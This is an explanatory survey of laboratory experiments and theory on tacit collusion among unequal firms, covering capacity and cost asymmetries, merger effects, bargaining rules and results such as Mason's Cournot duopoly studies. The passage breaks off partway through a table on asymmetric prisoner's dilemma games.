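# Unequal Firms, Mergers and Collusion in Laboratory Experiments

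## What is collusion, and how is it studied in the laboratory?

An oligopoly is a market with only a few sellers. If they all hold back output or keep prices high, each earns more than under competition, but each could earn even more by undercutting the others while they hold firm. Economists have studied how people respond to this temptation in the laboratory since about 1960. In a typical session, two or three volunteers each run an imaginary firm from a computer terminal. In every period they enter a price or a quantity, then see their rivals' choices and their own profit. They face the same rivals for 30 periods or more, and the experimenter pays them their accumulated profit in cash. Fonseca and Normann ran sessions like this at Royal Holloway, a college of the University of London, for *Mergers, Asymmetries and Collusion* (2008). Their 60 participants each spent about an hour in the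 laboratory and earned £16.34 on average, including £5 for turning up.

Rivals collude when they keep prices above, or output below, the competitive level. In tacit collusion they do this through repeated interaction alone, with each firm keeping its price high because it expects the others to retaliate if it does not. In explicit collusion the firms form a cartel, communicating to agree on prices or output. The distinction matters a great deal in law, since most jurisdictions forbid competitors to discuss prices at all, but much less in economic theory. As Fonseca and Normann (2012) point out in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, no court will enforce an illegal agreement, so a firm has the same incentive to break it as it would have had without the conversation. In the laboratory, the difference is whether the experimenter lets participants communicate through a chat window.

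Competition authorities also worry about tacit collusion. In the United States and Europe, they can block a merger because it would make such collusion more likely, a danger they call "coordinated effects". Engel (2015), in *Tacit Collusion*, complains that they have neglected the experimental evidence on when this happens.

### Why use the laboratory

Real mergers are hard to learn from because several things that affect prices can change at once: the merged firm may cut its costs, demand may shift with the wider economy, and new competitors may enter. In their 2008 experiment, Fonseca and Normann fixed demand and total capacity and allowed no cost savings, so that only the number and size of the firms varied. Real cartels are also hard to learn from, because the records cover only firms that chose to break the law, were caught and were prosecuted, and these may not resemble other firms.

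Price changes in real markets can be hard to interpret. *Antitrust* (Wellford, 1993), a survey written at the US Federal Trade Commission, retells how the economist Ronald Coase tired of antitrust because judges took rising prices for monopoly, falling prices for predation and steady prices for tacit collusion. In the laboratory, the experimenter sets the costs and demand, and so knows exactly the price that competition or monopoly would produce. The experimenter can also change one feature at a time, and other researchers can repeat the experiment with new people.

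Laboratory experiments cannot estimate the costs or demand of a particular industry, and most participants are students. Wellford reports that executives, traders and officials have generally behaved much as students do, with some exceptions. In one study, students and prisoners were about equally willing to conspire over prices until the experimenter added a random fine. The students then focused on the size of the fine, and the prisoners on the low odds of paying it. Wellford argues that laboratory results should be taken seriously because a theory that fails in a simple market built to its own assumptions is unlikely to do better in a complicated one. This argument supports rejecting theories more than it supports trusting them, since a theory can pass in the laboratory and still leave out factors that matter in a real industry.

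### Quantities, prices and capacities

Most of the experiments use one of three market models. In a Cournot market, firms choose quantities and total output sets the price. In a Bertrand market, firms choose prices and buyers go first to the cheapest firm. The 2012 experiment by Fonseca and Normann uses a very simple Bertrand market. Production costs nothing, and 300 simulated buyers each want one unit and will pay up to 100 points for it. The firm with the lowest price serves all of them, even if it undercuts its rivals by only one point.

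A Bertrand-Edgeworth market adds a limit on how many buyers each firm can serve. Once the cheapest firm has sold out, the remaining buyers move on to the next cheapest. In one version of the 2008 experiment, two firms could serve 201 buyers each, again with 300 buyers in total, so the firm with the higher price still sold to the 99 its rival could not supply. The strength of competition depends on how much spare capacity firms have. Firms with very little can price almost like monopolists, and a market with no capacity limits is an ordinary Bertrand market. In *Excess Capacity and Pricing in Bertrand-Edgeworth Markets*, Fonseca and Normann (2013) varied capacity in experimental markets and found that prices fell as capacity grew, though less steeply than theory implied.

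### Two benchmarks and an index

Economists measure how collusive a group of firms is by comparing its behaviour with two theoretical outcomes. The benchmark for no collusion is the static Nash equilibrium, in which no firm could gain in a single period by changing only its own choice. The benchmark for full collusion is the joint-profit maximum, the set of choices that maximises the firms' combined profit.

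A small Cournot market shows the gap between them. The demand and cost figures come from Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2021), *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*. Two identical firms produce at a cost of 1 per unit, and the price equals 81 minus their total output. A firm's best reply is to produce half the difference between 80 and its rival's output. Both firms do this only when each produces 26.7 units.

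| Outcome | Output per firm | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint-profit maximum | 20 | 41 | 800 |
| Static Nash equilibrium | 26.7 | 27.7 | 711 |
| Perfect competition (price equals cost) | 40 | 1 | 0 |

Both firms prefer the top row to the middle one, but the top row is not stable. If one firm makes 20 units, the other earns the most by making 30, which raises its own profit to 900 and cuts its partner's to 600.

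The index of collusion measures how far a group has moved from the static Nash equilibrium towards the joint-profit maximum:

index = (observed price − Nash price) ÷ (joint-profit-maximising price − Nash price)

Suppose each firm in the example makes 24 units. The price is then 33, and the index is 5.3 divided by 13.3, or 40 per cent. The same formula applied to profits gives 64 per cent, because the first cuts in output raise profits more than the last ones. The first index rises to 80 per cent if it is measured from the perfectly competitive price. An index value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which variable it uses and which benchmark it starts from. It can also fall below zero when firms produce more than the Nash quantity.

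In the 2012 Bertrand market, the Nash price is almost zero and the joint-profit maximum is 100, so the selling price is itself the index. The calculation is harder when capacity is limited. With 201 units each, a firm can always charge 100 and sell to the 99 leftover buyers, earning 9,900. It will therefore not price below about 49, where selling all 201 units would earn roughly the same amount. Above 49, each firm has a reason to undercut the other, so no single price is stable. In equilibrium the firms choose prices at random between 49 and 100, and the average price paid is 66. The pairs in the experiment averaged 78, roughly 37 per cent of the way from 66 to 100.

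### Repetition and the stopping rule

Collusion depends on firms meeting repeatedly, so that a firm can respond to a rival's price cut by cutting its own price. Experimenters therefore usually keep the same people together throughout, a procedure called fixed matching. Hanaki and Masiliūnas note that drawing new rivals every round would have made collusion very difficult to study.

A known last period undermines collusion in theory. Nobody can retaliate after it, so each firm should compete in that period whatever happened before. Colluding in the second-to-last period therefore earns no reward either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Experimenters usually avoid this problem with a random stopping rule, which Fréchette and Yuksel (2016), in *Infinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory*, trace to a 1978 paper by Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan. After each period the computer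 continues the game with a fixed probability, δ. A firm that earns 1 in every period it plays can then expect a total of 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ), which is 6 when δ is 5/6, a common choice. A firm that was certain to play forever, but valued each period's profit at only δ times the previous period's, would arrive at the same sum. The continuation probability therefore serves as the discount factor, the weight a firm puts on future profit. Theory also gives a minimum discount factor, below which collusion is not an equilibrium; in the example above it is about 0.53.

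People respond to the prospect of further play, at least in the prisoner's dilemma, a two-choice game with the same temptation to defect. Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, found that this prospect significantly reduced opportunistic behaviour, in close agreement with theory. Fréchette and Yuksel held δ at 0.75 and changed the payoffs so that the minimum δ for mutual cooperation rose from 0.29 to 0.86, and cooperation dropped significantly. How the game ends may matter less. Normann and Wallace (2004), in *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments*, compared known, unknown and random endings and found no significant difference in cooperation.

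Many oligopoly experiments depart from the textbook version by guaranteeing 20 or 30 periods before the lottery begins. With a continuation probability of 5/6, a participant in the first of 30 guaranteed periods has 29 more for certain and about five after that on average, while a participant in the thirtieth expects only those five. Future profits therefore matter more at the start than the continuation probability suggests. This makes it safer to use the minimum discount factor to rank markets by how easy collusion is than to treat it as a literal threshold, and Fonseca and Normann use it to rank markets.

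### How many equal firms can collude

When firms are identical, partial collusion is common in pairs, weaker with three firms and rare with four or more unless they can talk. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, found some collusion in Cournot pairs, output near the Nash level with three firms, and no collusion with four or five. Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018), in *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, pooled earlier studies with two experiments of their own and concluded that tacit collusion declines from two to three firms and again from three to four. When Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran Cournot markets for 1,200 periods, pairs slowly became more collusive, but no group of four did so permanently. Larger groups can collude when they talk, as average selling prices in the 2012 Bertrand experiment show. The same groups played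 first without chat and then with one minute of chat before every decision.

| Number of firms | Price without talk (0–100) | Price with talk (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 |

The slow improvement in pairs seems to need no sophisticated strategy. Friedman, Huck and colleagues attribute it to two simple habits. Players match their rival's quantity, and they keep adjusting in the same direction while profit rises and reverse when it falls. A player who expands output soon loses the gain because the rival expands too.

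It is less clear why extra firms reduce collusion so much. In a standard Cournot market, changing the number of firms also changes the gains from colluding and from cheating. Hanaki and Masiliūnas rewrote the payoffs to keep those gains the same for two, three and four firms, and the effect of the number of firms on average output disappeared. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, also held the main payoffs constant, and with them the minimum discount factor, but still saw cooperation fall as groups grew. The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because the first experiment used 20 rounds of Cournot competition and the second used an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma in continuous time. Together they leave open how much the number of firms alone reduces collusion.

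The choice of benchmark can change which group appears more collusive. In the 2008 capacity experiment, pairs of equal firms charged 78, while groups of three charged 65. But the Nash price for three firms was only 32, so their price was 48 per cent of the way from the Nash price to the joint-profit maximum, compared with 37 per cent for the pairs.

### Ways of being unequal

In all these examples the market is symmetric, meaning the firms have identical costs and capacities. Experimenters most often make a market asymmetric by giving the firms different marginal costs, the cost of making one more unit. If the second firm in the Cournot example paid 11 per unit instead of 1, the low-cost firm would produce 30 units in the static Nash equilibrium and the high-cost firm would produce 20. In Bertrand-Edgeworth markets, the firms usually differ in capacity. For instance, Fonseca and Normann paired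 a large firm that could serve 268 buyers with a small firm that could serve 134.

Firms with identical costs can also be unequal if one commits to a quantity first and the other sees it before choosing its own. In the Cournot example, the first mover would then produce 40 units and the follower 20, and the first mover would earn twice as much. The follower is weaker because it has to choose after the leader's output is fixed, whereas a high-cost firm earns less on every unit it sells, and a small firm can take only a limited number of customers from its rival, however low its price.

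## Why would unequal firms find it harder to collude?

Inequality can hinder collusion in two ways. It can make retaliation too mild to deter undercutting. It can also make agreement harder to reach, because unequal firms may want different prices and have no obvious way to share the gains. Firms usually want the same price if they differ only in capacity, but not if their costs differ. *Optimal Collusion under Cost Asymmetry* (Miklós-Thal, 2008) adds that an efficient firm may be reluctant to collude at all, since it already earns a good profit under competition.

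### The incentive to cheat

A firm that is deciding whether to keep to a collusive price has three profits to compare. It earns π_c in each period while everyone colludes, π_d in the one period in which it undercuts the others, and π_p in each later period, once they have retaliated. If retaliation lasts forever, colluding is worth π_c/(1 − δ) and cheating is worth π_d + δπ_p/(1 − δ). Colluding is worth at least as much when

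δ ≥ (π_d − π_c) ÷ (π_d − π_p)

The right-hand side is the firm's minimum discount factor, and collusion is an equilibrium only if δ is at least as high as every firm's minimum. In the earlier Cournot example with two identical firms, the three profits were 800, 900 and 711, so the minimum is 100 ÷ 189, or 0.53. A milder punishment means a higher π_p, which shrinks the denominator and raises the minimum.

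*Capacity constraints, Mergers and Collusion* (Compte, Jenny and Rey, 2003) applies this reasoning to Bertrand-Edgeworth markets with unequal capacities. Fonseca and Normann use a simplified version in which production costs nothing and M buyers each want one unit. Total capacity K exceeds M, but any firm's rivals together have too little capacity to serve all the buyers, so even the firm with the highest price keeps some customers. When all the firms charge the highest price buyers will pay, each sells in proportion to its capacity. A firm that slightly undercuts this price sells its full capacity, but from then on the firms play the static Nash equilibrium.

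The table shows the firms' resulting profits when there are 300 buyers who will each pay up to 100, first for two equal firms and then for a large and a small firm with the same total capacity of 402.

| Profit per period | Equal firm (201) | Large firm (268) | Small firm (134) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colluding at 100 | 15,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Undercutting once | 20,100 | 26,800 | 13,400 |
| Static Nash (punishment) | 9,900 | 16,600 | 8,300 |
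| Minimum discount factor | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Cheating raises a firm's profit by 34 per cent, whether the firms are equal or unequal, because every firm has 34 per cent more capacity than it uses while colluding. But punishment reduces each unequal firm's collusive profit by only 17 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for an equal firm.

The punishment is mild because the small firm can do little harm to the large one. Whatever price the small firm sets, it can serve only 134 buyers, and the large firm can charge the other 166 the full 100. An equal firm has only 99 such buyers. The small firm also earns more once collusion has broken down, because its rival has less reason to cut prices. Harsher retaliation could hurt the small firm more, but it could not push the large firm's earnings below 16,600, so the minimum discount factor would still be 0.67.

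In general, if k is the capacity of the largest firm, each firm's gain from cheating is proportional to (K − M)/K, and the gap between its cheating and punishment profits is proportional to (K − M)/k. The minimum discount factor is the first divided by the second, or k/K, which is the largest firm's share of industry capacity and is the same for every firm. Colluding at a lower price would raise this minimum, so in this model the firms either charge the full 100 or do not collude.

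### Why competition gives the opposite ranking

The customers who protect a large firm from punishment also allow it to charge more when nobody is colluding. Economists call price rises that come from each firm's own short-run incentives "unilateral effects". In the capacity model, the average static Nash price and the minimum discount factor both rise with the size of the largest firm. Fonseca and Normann calculated both for four markets, each with 300 buyers and a total capacity of 402.

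| Capacities | Static Nash price | Minimum discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| 134, 134, 134 | 32 | 0.33 |
| 160, 134, 108 | 48 | 0.40 |
| 201, 201 | 66 | 0.50 |
| 268, 134 | 83 | 0.67 |

The last market should have the highest prices if firms simply compete, but the lowest if prices depend on how easily firms can collude. These opposite predictions made the model worth testing in the laboratory.

Because the collusion ranking depends only on the largest firm's share, it implies that three equal firms should collude more easily than two. Most experiments with equal firms suggest the opposite. The model omits whatever makes it hard for a larger group to coordinate, so its prediction about inequality is more credible when the number of firms stays the same.

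### Mergers that involve the largest firm

A merger changes both the number of firms and their relative sizes. Suppose two of three firms with 134 units each merge, which leaves a large firm with 268 and a small one with 134. If firms collude whenever they can, the effect on prices depends on how much weight they put on future profit:

- With a discount factor below 0.33, they cannot collude before or after the merger, and the average price rises from 32 to 83.
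- Between 0.33 and 0.67, the merger ends collusion, and the price falls from 100 to 83.
- Above 0.67, they collude both before and after, and the price stays at 100.

The same merger can therefore raise prices, lower them or leave them unchanged. Someone screening mergers with concentration measures based on market shares would flag it in all three cases.

The capacity result holds only when the largest firm's rivals cannot serve the whole market without it. When they can, Compte and colleagues find that retaliation can reduce any firm's profit to zero, and inequality no longer weakens it. Inequality can even make collusion easier. For example, if three firms can each serve all 300 buyers, each sells to 100 while colluding and could triple its sales by undercutting, which gives a minimum discount factor of 0.67. If one firm instead has 600 units of capacity and the others have 150 each, the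 large firm cannot use its extra capacity, and the two small firms can still take all its customers. No firm can then more than double its sales, so the minimum falls to 0.50. In such markets, a merger makes collusion easier or leaves it unchanged, provided the largest firm's rivals can still cover the market afterwards.

Compte and colleagues apply their formula to Nestlé's 1992 takeover of Perrier. They estimate that Nestlé and another company, BSN, could each have supplied about a third of the French bottled-water market, while Perrier could have supplied all of it. With these estimates, the minimum discount factor for collusion is about 0.60 before the merger and 0.75 after it. The companies planned to transfer Perrier's Volvic brand to BSN, which would have left two firms of similar size. The European Commission objected to the merger both with and without that transfer, and accepted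 it only after Nestlé promised to sell other brands and three billion litres of capacity to a third party. Compte and colleagues argue that such remedies can make collusion easier, because moving capacity from the largest firm to its rivals makes the firms more equal.

Other models reach similar conclusions. Vasconcelos (2005), in *Tacit Collusion, Cost Asymmetries, and Mergers*, studies firms that choose quantities and own unequal shares of an asset that lowers marginal cost. A merger combines the partners' assets, and it hinders collusion if it makes ownership more unequal.

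In Kühn (2004), *The Coordinated Effects of Mergers in Differentiated Products Markets*, firms own different numbers of brands. The smallest firm is the most tempted to undercut, since most of the customers it could attract buy rival brands. A firm with one brand out of ten can draw customers from nine rival brands, while a firm with seven can draw them from only three. The largest firm is the least willing to join a price war, because it would have to sell so many of its own products cheaply. This is almost the reverse of the capacity model, in which the largest firm is the hard one to deter, but the predicted effects of mergers are much the same. If the largest firm acquires brands and the smallest stays the same size, the minimum discount factor rises and the highest price the firms can sustain falls. Collusion becomes easier if the smallest firm acquires brands and the largest stays the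 same size.

Kühn derived these results for agreements in which all firms charge the same price at any given time, even during a price war. He also allowed more flexible agreements in a numerical example with two firms. There, making fairly equal firms less equal lowered the smaller firm's prices and raised the larger firm's, but total profit still fell. This suggests that colluding firms would have little reason to propose a merger that made them slightly less equal, unless it brought another benefit, such as lower costs.

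### When firms cannot see each other's prices

These models assume that every firm notices a price cut at once. In many business-to-business markets, sellers negotiate prices privately, and a firm that loses sales cannot tell whether a rival has undercut it or demand is weak. *Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Asymmetric Firms* (Garrod and Olczak, 2017) adds this uncertainty to the capacity model. Each firm sees only its own price and sales, and the number of buyers varies from period to period.

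Firms can still detect cheating when demand varies only a little. Suppose there are always at least 300 buyers. In the market with capacities of 268 and 134, the large firm sells at least 200 units while both firms collude, so if it sells fewer, it can tell that the small firm has cheated. When the small firm undercuts it, the large firm sells only to the buyers left after the first 134, which means fewer than 200 units as long as there are fewer than 334 buyers. With two equal firms, cheating can be detected in this way as long as there are fewer than 351 buyers. The smaller the smallest firm, the fewer customers it takes when it cheats, and the harder its cheating is to detect.

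If demand varies more than this, firms will sometimes see sales low enough to suggest cheating even when no firm has cheated. They must still respond with a period of low prices, because otherwise firms could cheat without being punished. The minimum discount factor becomes the largest firm's share of capacity divided by the probability that a collusive period passes without a false alarm. For example, if false alarms occur in a fifth of periods, a share of 0.67 gives a minimum of 0.83. A merger that enlarges the largest firm still makes collusion harder, but one that enlarges the smallest firm now makes it easier.

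In the original capacity model, firms that can collude always charge the monopoly price, so collusion is the worst outcome for buyers. In Garrod and Olczak's model, false alarms trigger price wars, so colluding firms alternate between high and low prices. With large enough swings in demand, equal firms that collude charge less on average than very unequal firms that compete. Splitting up a dominant firm can then benefit buyers even if it makes collusion possible.

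Ganslandt, Persson and Vasconcelos (2012), in *Endogenous Mergers and Collusion in Asymmetric Market Structures*, challenge the usual view more directly. In their model, a cartel's leaders must pay a fixed cost to set it up. The leaders need to be large enough to recover that cost, but the small firms need a large enough share of the gains to stay in the cartel. Moderate inequality best satisfies both conditions. If an authority forbids mergers that would make firms equal, the firms may choose mergers that leave them moderately unequal, with a higher risk of collusion. This argument fits an organised cartel better than tacit collusion, which has no comparable setup cost.

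### Unequal costs and the choice of punishment

Cost differences can weaken retaliation as well. For example, suppose two firms in a Bertrand market have unit costs of 13 and 25, and the number of units sold is 91 minus the price. Alone, the low-cost firm would charge 52 and earn 1,521. If collusion breaks down, it can price just below 25, keep the whole market and earn about 792. Splitting the sales equally at a price of 52 would earn it only 761, so it would never agree to do so. Giving it about two-thirds of the sales would make colluding more profitable for it than competing, but would leave the high-cost firm with more to gain by cheating. With the best possible division of sales, collusion requires a discount factor of at least 0.68, compared with 0.50 for two firms with the same costs.

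Miklós-Thal points out that this obstacle depends on how the firms retaliate. The high-cost firm could threaten to charge 13, which would force the low-cost firm to do the same and earn nothing. If the low-cost firm believes the threat, an equal split at 52 again needs a discount factor of only 0.50. But the high-cost firm would be pricing 12 below its own cost, and would lose money if any customer bought from it. The threat is consistent with equilibrium because the low-cost firm serves everyone at that price, but it requires the two firms to share a fairly elaborate understanding. People who cannot talk seem unlikely to arrive at one, and most of the theory assumes the milder punishment.

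### Agreeing on how to share

Even when no firm would cheat, the firms still have to choose what to agree on. The same two firms illustrate the difficulty if they choose quantities instead and the price equals 91 minus total output. *The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion* (Martin, Normann and colleagues, 2025) uses this Cournot market among others. In the static Nash equilibrium, the price is 43. The low-cost firm produces 30 units and earns 900, and the high-cost firm produces 18 units and earns 324.

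The joint-profit maximum is 1,521, almost 300 more than the firms earn together in the Nash equilibrium. To reach it, the low-cost firm must produce all 39 units, since it makes each one for 12 less, and the high-cost firm must close and give up its profit of 324. The high-cost firm would agree if the low-cost firm compensated it with money, called a side payment. Any payment between 324 and 621 would leave neither firm worse off. Miklós-Thal finds that, with side payments, cost differences generally make collusion easier, because there is more to gain by moving production to the cheaper firm. But such payments are usually illegal, and rivals who never speak have no obvious way to arrange them. Fischer and Normann (2019), in *Collusion and bargaining in asymmetric Cournot duopoly*, therefore consider joint-profit maximisation implausible in a market like this.

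Without side payments, the low-cost firm can share the gains from collusion only by letting its rival produce, which lowers their combined profit. At a price of 52, it loses 39 in profit on every unit it hands over, while the high-cost firm gains only 27. The firms also prefer different prices, since the low-cost firm would like 52 but a monopolist with the other firm's costs would charge 58.

Economists describe the available divisions with a profit frontier, which shows the most one firm can earn for each level of the other's profit. At any fixed price, the firms face a straight-line trade-off. At a price of 52, the line runs from a profit of 1,521 if only the low-cost firm sells to 1,053 if only the high-cost firm sells. At 58, it runs from 1,485 to 1,089. The frontier follows the highest line at each point, so it curves inwards, towards zero profit for both firms. Bishop described this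 convex frontier in 1960, and Schmalensee analysed it further in 1987.

Because of this shape, the firms can earn more by taking turns than by producing together. If the low-cost firm had the market to itself in two periods out of three, it would average 1,014 per period and the high-cost firm 363. If both produced in every period and the high-cost firm still earned 363, the low-cost firm could earn at most about 1,004. But taking equal turns would give the low-cost firm only 761, less than it earns by competing. Both firms gain only if the low-cost firm gets between 59 and 70 per cent of the turns, and they would have to find such a ratio without discussing it.

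Bargaining theory has several rules for choosing a point on the frontier. The rules differ in how they use the disagreement profits, which the firms would earn if they failed to agree. Here, those are the static Nash profits.

- An equal split gives both firms the same profit and ignores what they would earn without an agreement.
- Equal relative gains, a rule from Roth and Malouf (1979), raises both firms' profits by the same percentage above their disagreement profits.
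- The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, from 1975, gives each firm the same fraction of the gain it would make by moving from its disagreement profit to the highest profit it could hope for. Martin and colleagues take that highest profit to be what the firm would earn as a monopolist, which is 1,521 or 1,089 here.

| Outcome | Low-cost firm's profit | High-cost firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Static Nash equilibrium | 900 | 324 |
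| Joint-profit maximum | 1,521 | 0 |
| Equal split | 630 | 630 |
| Equal relative gains | 1,006 | 362 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 958 | 396 |

Two identical firms would reach the same division under all three rules. Here the equal split would give the low-cost firm 30 per cent less than its Nash profit, so it has no reason to accept. The other two rules benefit both firms, but each firm prefers a different one.

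The choice between them also affects the incentive to cheat. Suppose the firms punish cheating by returning to the Nash outputs. Under equal relative gains, the minimum discount factor is 0.41 for the low-cost firm and 0.66 for the high-cost firm, which gets a small share and can gain a lot by expanding. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, the figures are 0.60 and 0.48, so the low-cost firm has the stronger incentive to cheat. Under either rule, one firm needs a discount factor above 0.53, the minimum for two identical firms.

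## Do firms with unequal costs restrict output less?

In Cournot experiments, pairs of firms with unequal costs usually stay closer to the static Nash equilibrium than pairs with equal costs. Much of the evidence comes from *Duopoly Behavior in Asymmetric Markets* (Mason, Phillips and Nowell, 1992), which compared 19 pairs in which both firms had low costs, 21 in which both had high costs, and 25 with one firm of each kind. Every pair chose outputs for at least 35 periods. The mixed pairs cooperated less than the equal pairs and took longer to reach stable outputs.

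*An Experimental Analysis of the Complications in Colluding when Firms are Asymmetric* (Mason, 2018) describes the sessions and reanalyses the choices of the low-cost and mixed pairs. Each player had a table showing the profit from every combination of the two players' choices. The two sat in different rooms, and a monitor carried their choices between them on slips of paper. From period 35 onwards, each period had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, which corresponds to a discount factor of 0.8. A player who ran out of money had to leave, which would have given the rival a monopoly. Low-cost players could have driven out high-cost rivals without making a loss themselves, but none did.

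The price in these markets was 4 minus one twenty-fourth of total output. Low-cost firms produced at no cost, and high-cost firms paid 0.5 per unit. Mason calls the low-cost firm "large" and the high-cost firm "small", although only their costs differ.

### How far each pair moved from the Nash equilibrium

Mason estimated how each player's output depended on what both players had produced in the previous three periods. Players tended to produce less after their rival had produced more, and vice versa, so a player who cut output could expect the rival to offset part of the cut. He used these responses to estimate long-run behaviour, by calculating the outputs at which neither player would make further changes.

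| Output | Low-cost pair, each firm | Mixed pair, low-cost firm | Mixed pair, high-cost firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static Nash equilibrium | 32 | 36 | 24 |
| Joint-profit maximum | 24 | 48 | 0 |
| Estimated long-run output | 29.22 | 33.21 | 24.51 |
| Standard error of the estimate | 0.95 | 1.99 | 4.31 |

Every extra unit lowers the price by the same amount, so total output is enough to calculate the index of collusion:

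- The low-cost pairs would produce 64 units in the Nash equilibrium and 48 at the joint-profit maximum. They produced 58.44, which is 5.56 of the possible 16 units of restraint, or 35 per cent.
- The mixed pairs would produce 60 units in the Nash equilibrium and 48 at the joint-profit maximum. They produced 57.72, which is 2.28 of the possible 12 units, or 19 per cent.

The mixed pairs' estimated total output is slightly lower than that of the low-cost pairs, and the resulting price is slightly higher, at 1.60 compared with 1.57, so buyers would have seen almost no difference between the two markets. The mixed pairs still score lower on the index because a high-cost firm would produce less even without collusion, so the same total output requires less restraint.

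The contrast is sharper in profits. On the same estimates, the low-cost pairs achieved 57 per cent of the possible increase in joint profit, and the mixed pairs only 10 per cent. Maximising joint profit in a mixed pair would require the high-cost firm to close, but it still made more than two-fifths of the pair's output.

### Is the high-cost firm to blame?

The low-cost firm in a mixed pair produced 2.8 units less than its Nash output, almost exactly the same reduction as a firm in an equal pair. The high-cost firm produced half a unit more than its Nash output. Mason concludes that "it is the small producer that spoils the cooperative efforts of rivals". At these outputs, the high-cost firm earns 26.8 per period, compared with 24 in the Nash equilibrium, while the low-cost firm earns 53.0, compared with 54.

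Mason's theory implies the opposite pattern. His diagram plots the low-cost firm's output on one axis and the high-cost firm's on the other. Each firm has a curve, which he calls its incentive constraint, showing the combinations of outputs at which it would be just willing to keep colluding if cheating meant a permanent return to the Nash outputs. The two curves cross at the Nash equilibrium and again at the most collusive outcome the firms can sustain.

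A third line shows what happens if both firms cut output by the same percentage. It meets the low-cost firm's curve well before output reaches the most collusive level, because the low-cost firm gains less from a proportional cut and has more reason to cheat. The firms could cut output further only by giving the low-cost firm more than its Nash share. Mason suggests that the high-cost firm will resist such a division as unfair, and that the firms can therefore restrict output only a little.

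The incentive constraint should not have stopped the players in this experiment, however. If both firms had cut their Nash output by a fifth, to 28.8 and 19.2, total output would have been 48, the same as at the joint-profit maximum. The low-cost firm's profit would have risen from 54 to 57.6, and the high-cost firm's from 24 to 28.8. The minimum discount factors would have been 0.52 for the low-cost firm and 0.38 for the high-cost firm, both well below 0.8 and no higher than the 0.53 for two identical firms. The mixed pairs could therefore have made a large proportional cut without giving either firm a reason to cheat. Something else must have made it hard for them to restrict output, perhaps the need to find an arrangement that both would accept.

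The estimates are also too imprecise to show whether the high-cost or the low-cost firm was responsible. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 16 to 33 units for the high-cost firm's output and about 29 to 37 for the low-cost firm's. Each interval includes both the firm's Nash output and an output 9 per cent lower, which is how far firms in the equal pairs cut back. Only the equal pairs clearly produced less than the Nash quantity, with an interval of 27 to 31 for each firm.

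The index for the mixed pairs is uncertain for the same reason. If the errors in the two estimates were independent, total output would have a standard error of about 4.7 units, twice the estimated reduction of 2.3. The true standard error could be smaller, since rivals' outputs tend to move in opposite directions. Mason reports that choices in the mixed pairs were significantly closer to the Nash equilibrium overall, which agrees with the 1992 analysis. The evidence that mixed pairs collude less is therefore stronger than the evidence about which firm in the pair prevents collusion.

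Even if the point estimates are exactly right, "spoils" may be too strong a word, because a self-interested firm produces more than its Nash quantity when its rival cuts output. When the low-cost firm produces only 33.21 units, the high-cost firm maximises its own profit for the period by producing 25.4. It produced 24.51, so it was still holding back a little. The low-cost firm held back more, producing about 2.5 units less than its own best reply.

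### Dislike of inequality, or impatience

Mason offers two explanations for the way output was divided. One is that players dislike earning different amounts. He represents this by subtracting a penalty from each player's profit:

satisfaction = own profit − γ × (difference between the two profits)

The parameter γ measures how strongly a player dislikes the gap. The low-cost player can narrow it by producing less, and the high-cost player by producing more. If γ is 0.1 for both players, their single-period equilibrium outputs change from 36 and 24 to 33 and 27, but the total is still 60. In this example, a dislike of inequality changes the division of output but does not reduce collusion, so it can explain only part of the result.

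Mason's other explanation is that high-cost players are less patient. A player who puts less weight on future profit needs a larger share now to keep colluding. But both members of a pair faced the same minimum number of periods and the same stopping rule, so the design gave high-cost players no reason to be less patient than their partners.

An earlier experiment casts doubt on the role of inequality. Mason and Phillips (1997), in *Information And Cost Asymmetry In Experimental Duopoly Markets*, varied whether players knew how profitable the market was for their rival. Pairs with equal costs colluded more when they had this information. In pairs with unequal costs, the information did not change total output, but it raised the low-cost firm's share, which reduced industry costs. If players had been trying to equalise their profits, that share should have fallen once both could see the gap.

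A simple interpretation of the result for equal pairs is that a player who learns that the rival has the same profit table can see that equal output cuts would benefit both equally. Learning that the rival has a different table doesn't suggest any particular agreement, just as the bargaining rules give different results when costs differ.

### More time to decide

Pairs with unequal costs are slow to settle, so a laboratory session might end before they learn to collude. *Do short-term laboratory experiments provide valid descriptions of long-term economic interactions?* (Normann, Requate and Waichman, 2013) tested whether short sessions distort behaviour in Cournot pairs with equal and unequal costs. Some participants played over the internet for more than a month, making one decision a day. Others made the same number of decisions within about an hour, either online or in the laboratory.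 Behaviour did not differ between the long and short versions when costs were equal, and differed only slightly when they were unequal.

Too little time to think is therefore unlikely to explain why mixed pairs collude so little. The experiment does not rule out too little practice, since the month-long version had no more periods than the short one. Fischer and Normann also found that unequal pairs who could not talk essentially played the static Nash equilibrium.

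### Unequal payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma

Making costs unequal in a Cournot market also changes the Nash outputs and the gains from colluding. In the simpler prisoner's dilemma, an experimenter can make the payoffs unequal while leaving the rest of the game much the same.

*Cooperation in Symmetric and Asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Beckenkamp, Hennig-Schmidt and Maier-Rigaud, 2007) compared three versions of the prisoner's dilemma, with 54 students at the University of Bonn. Nine pairs played each version for 40 periods. In two versions, both players had the same payoffs, which were a third smaller in the low-payoff game than in the high-payoff game. In the unequal version, one player had the high payoffs and the other had the low ones. In every version, a player who cooperated while the other defected received nothing.

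| Version | Both cooperate | Both defect | Defecting alone | Cooperation rate | Pairs that cooperated for more than 20 periods in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, low payoffs | 8 each | 4 each | 12 | 70% | 7 of 9 |
| Equal, high payoffs | 12 each | 6 each | 18 | 59% | 4 of 9 |
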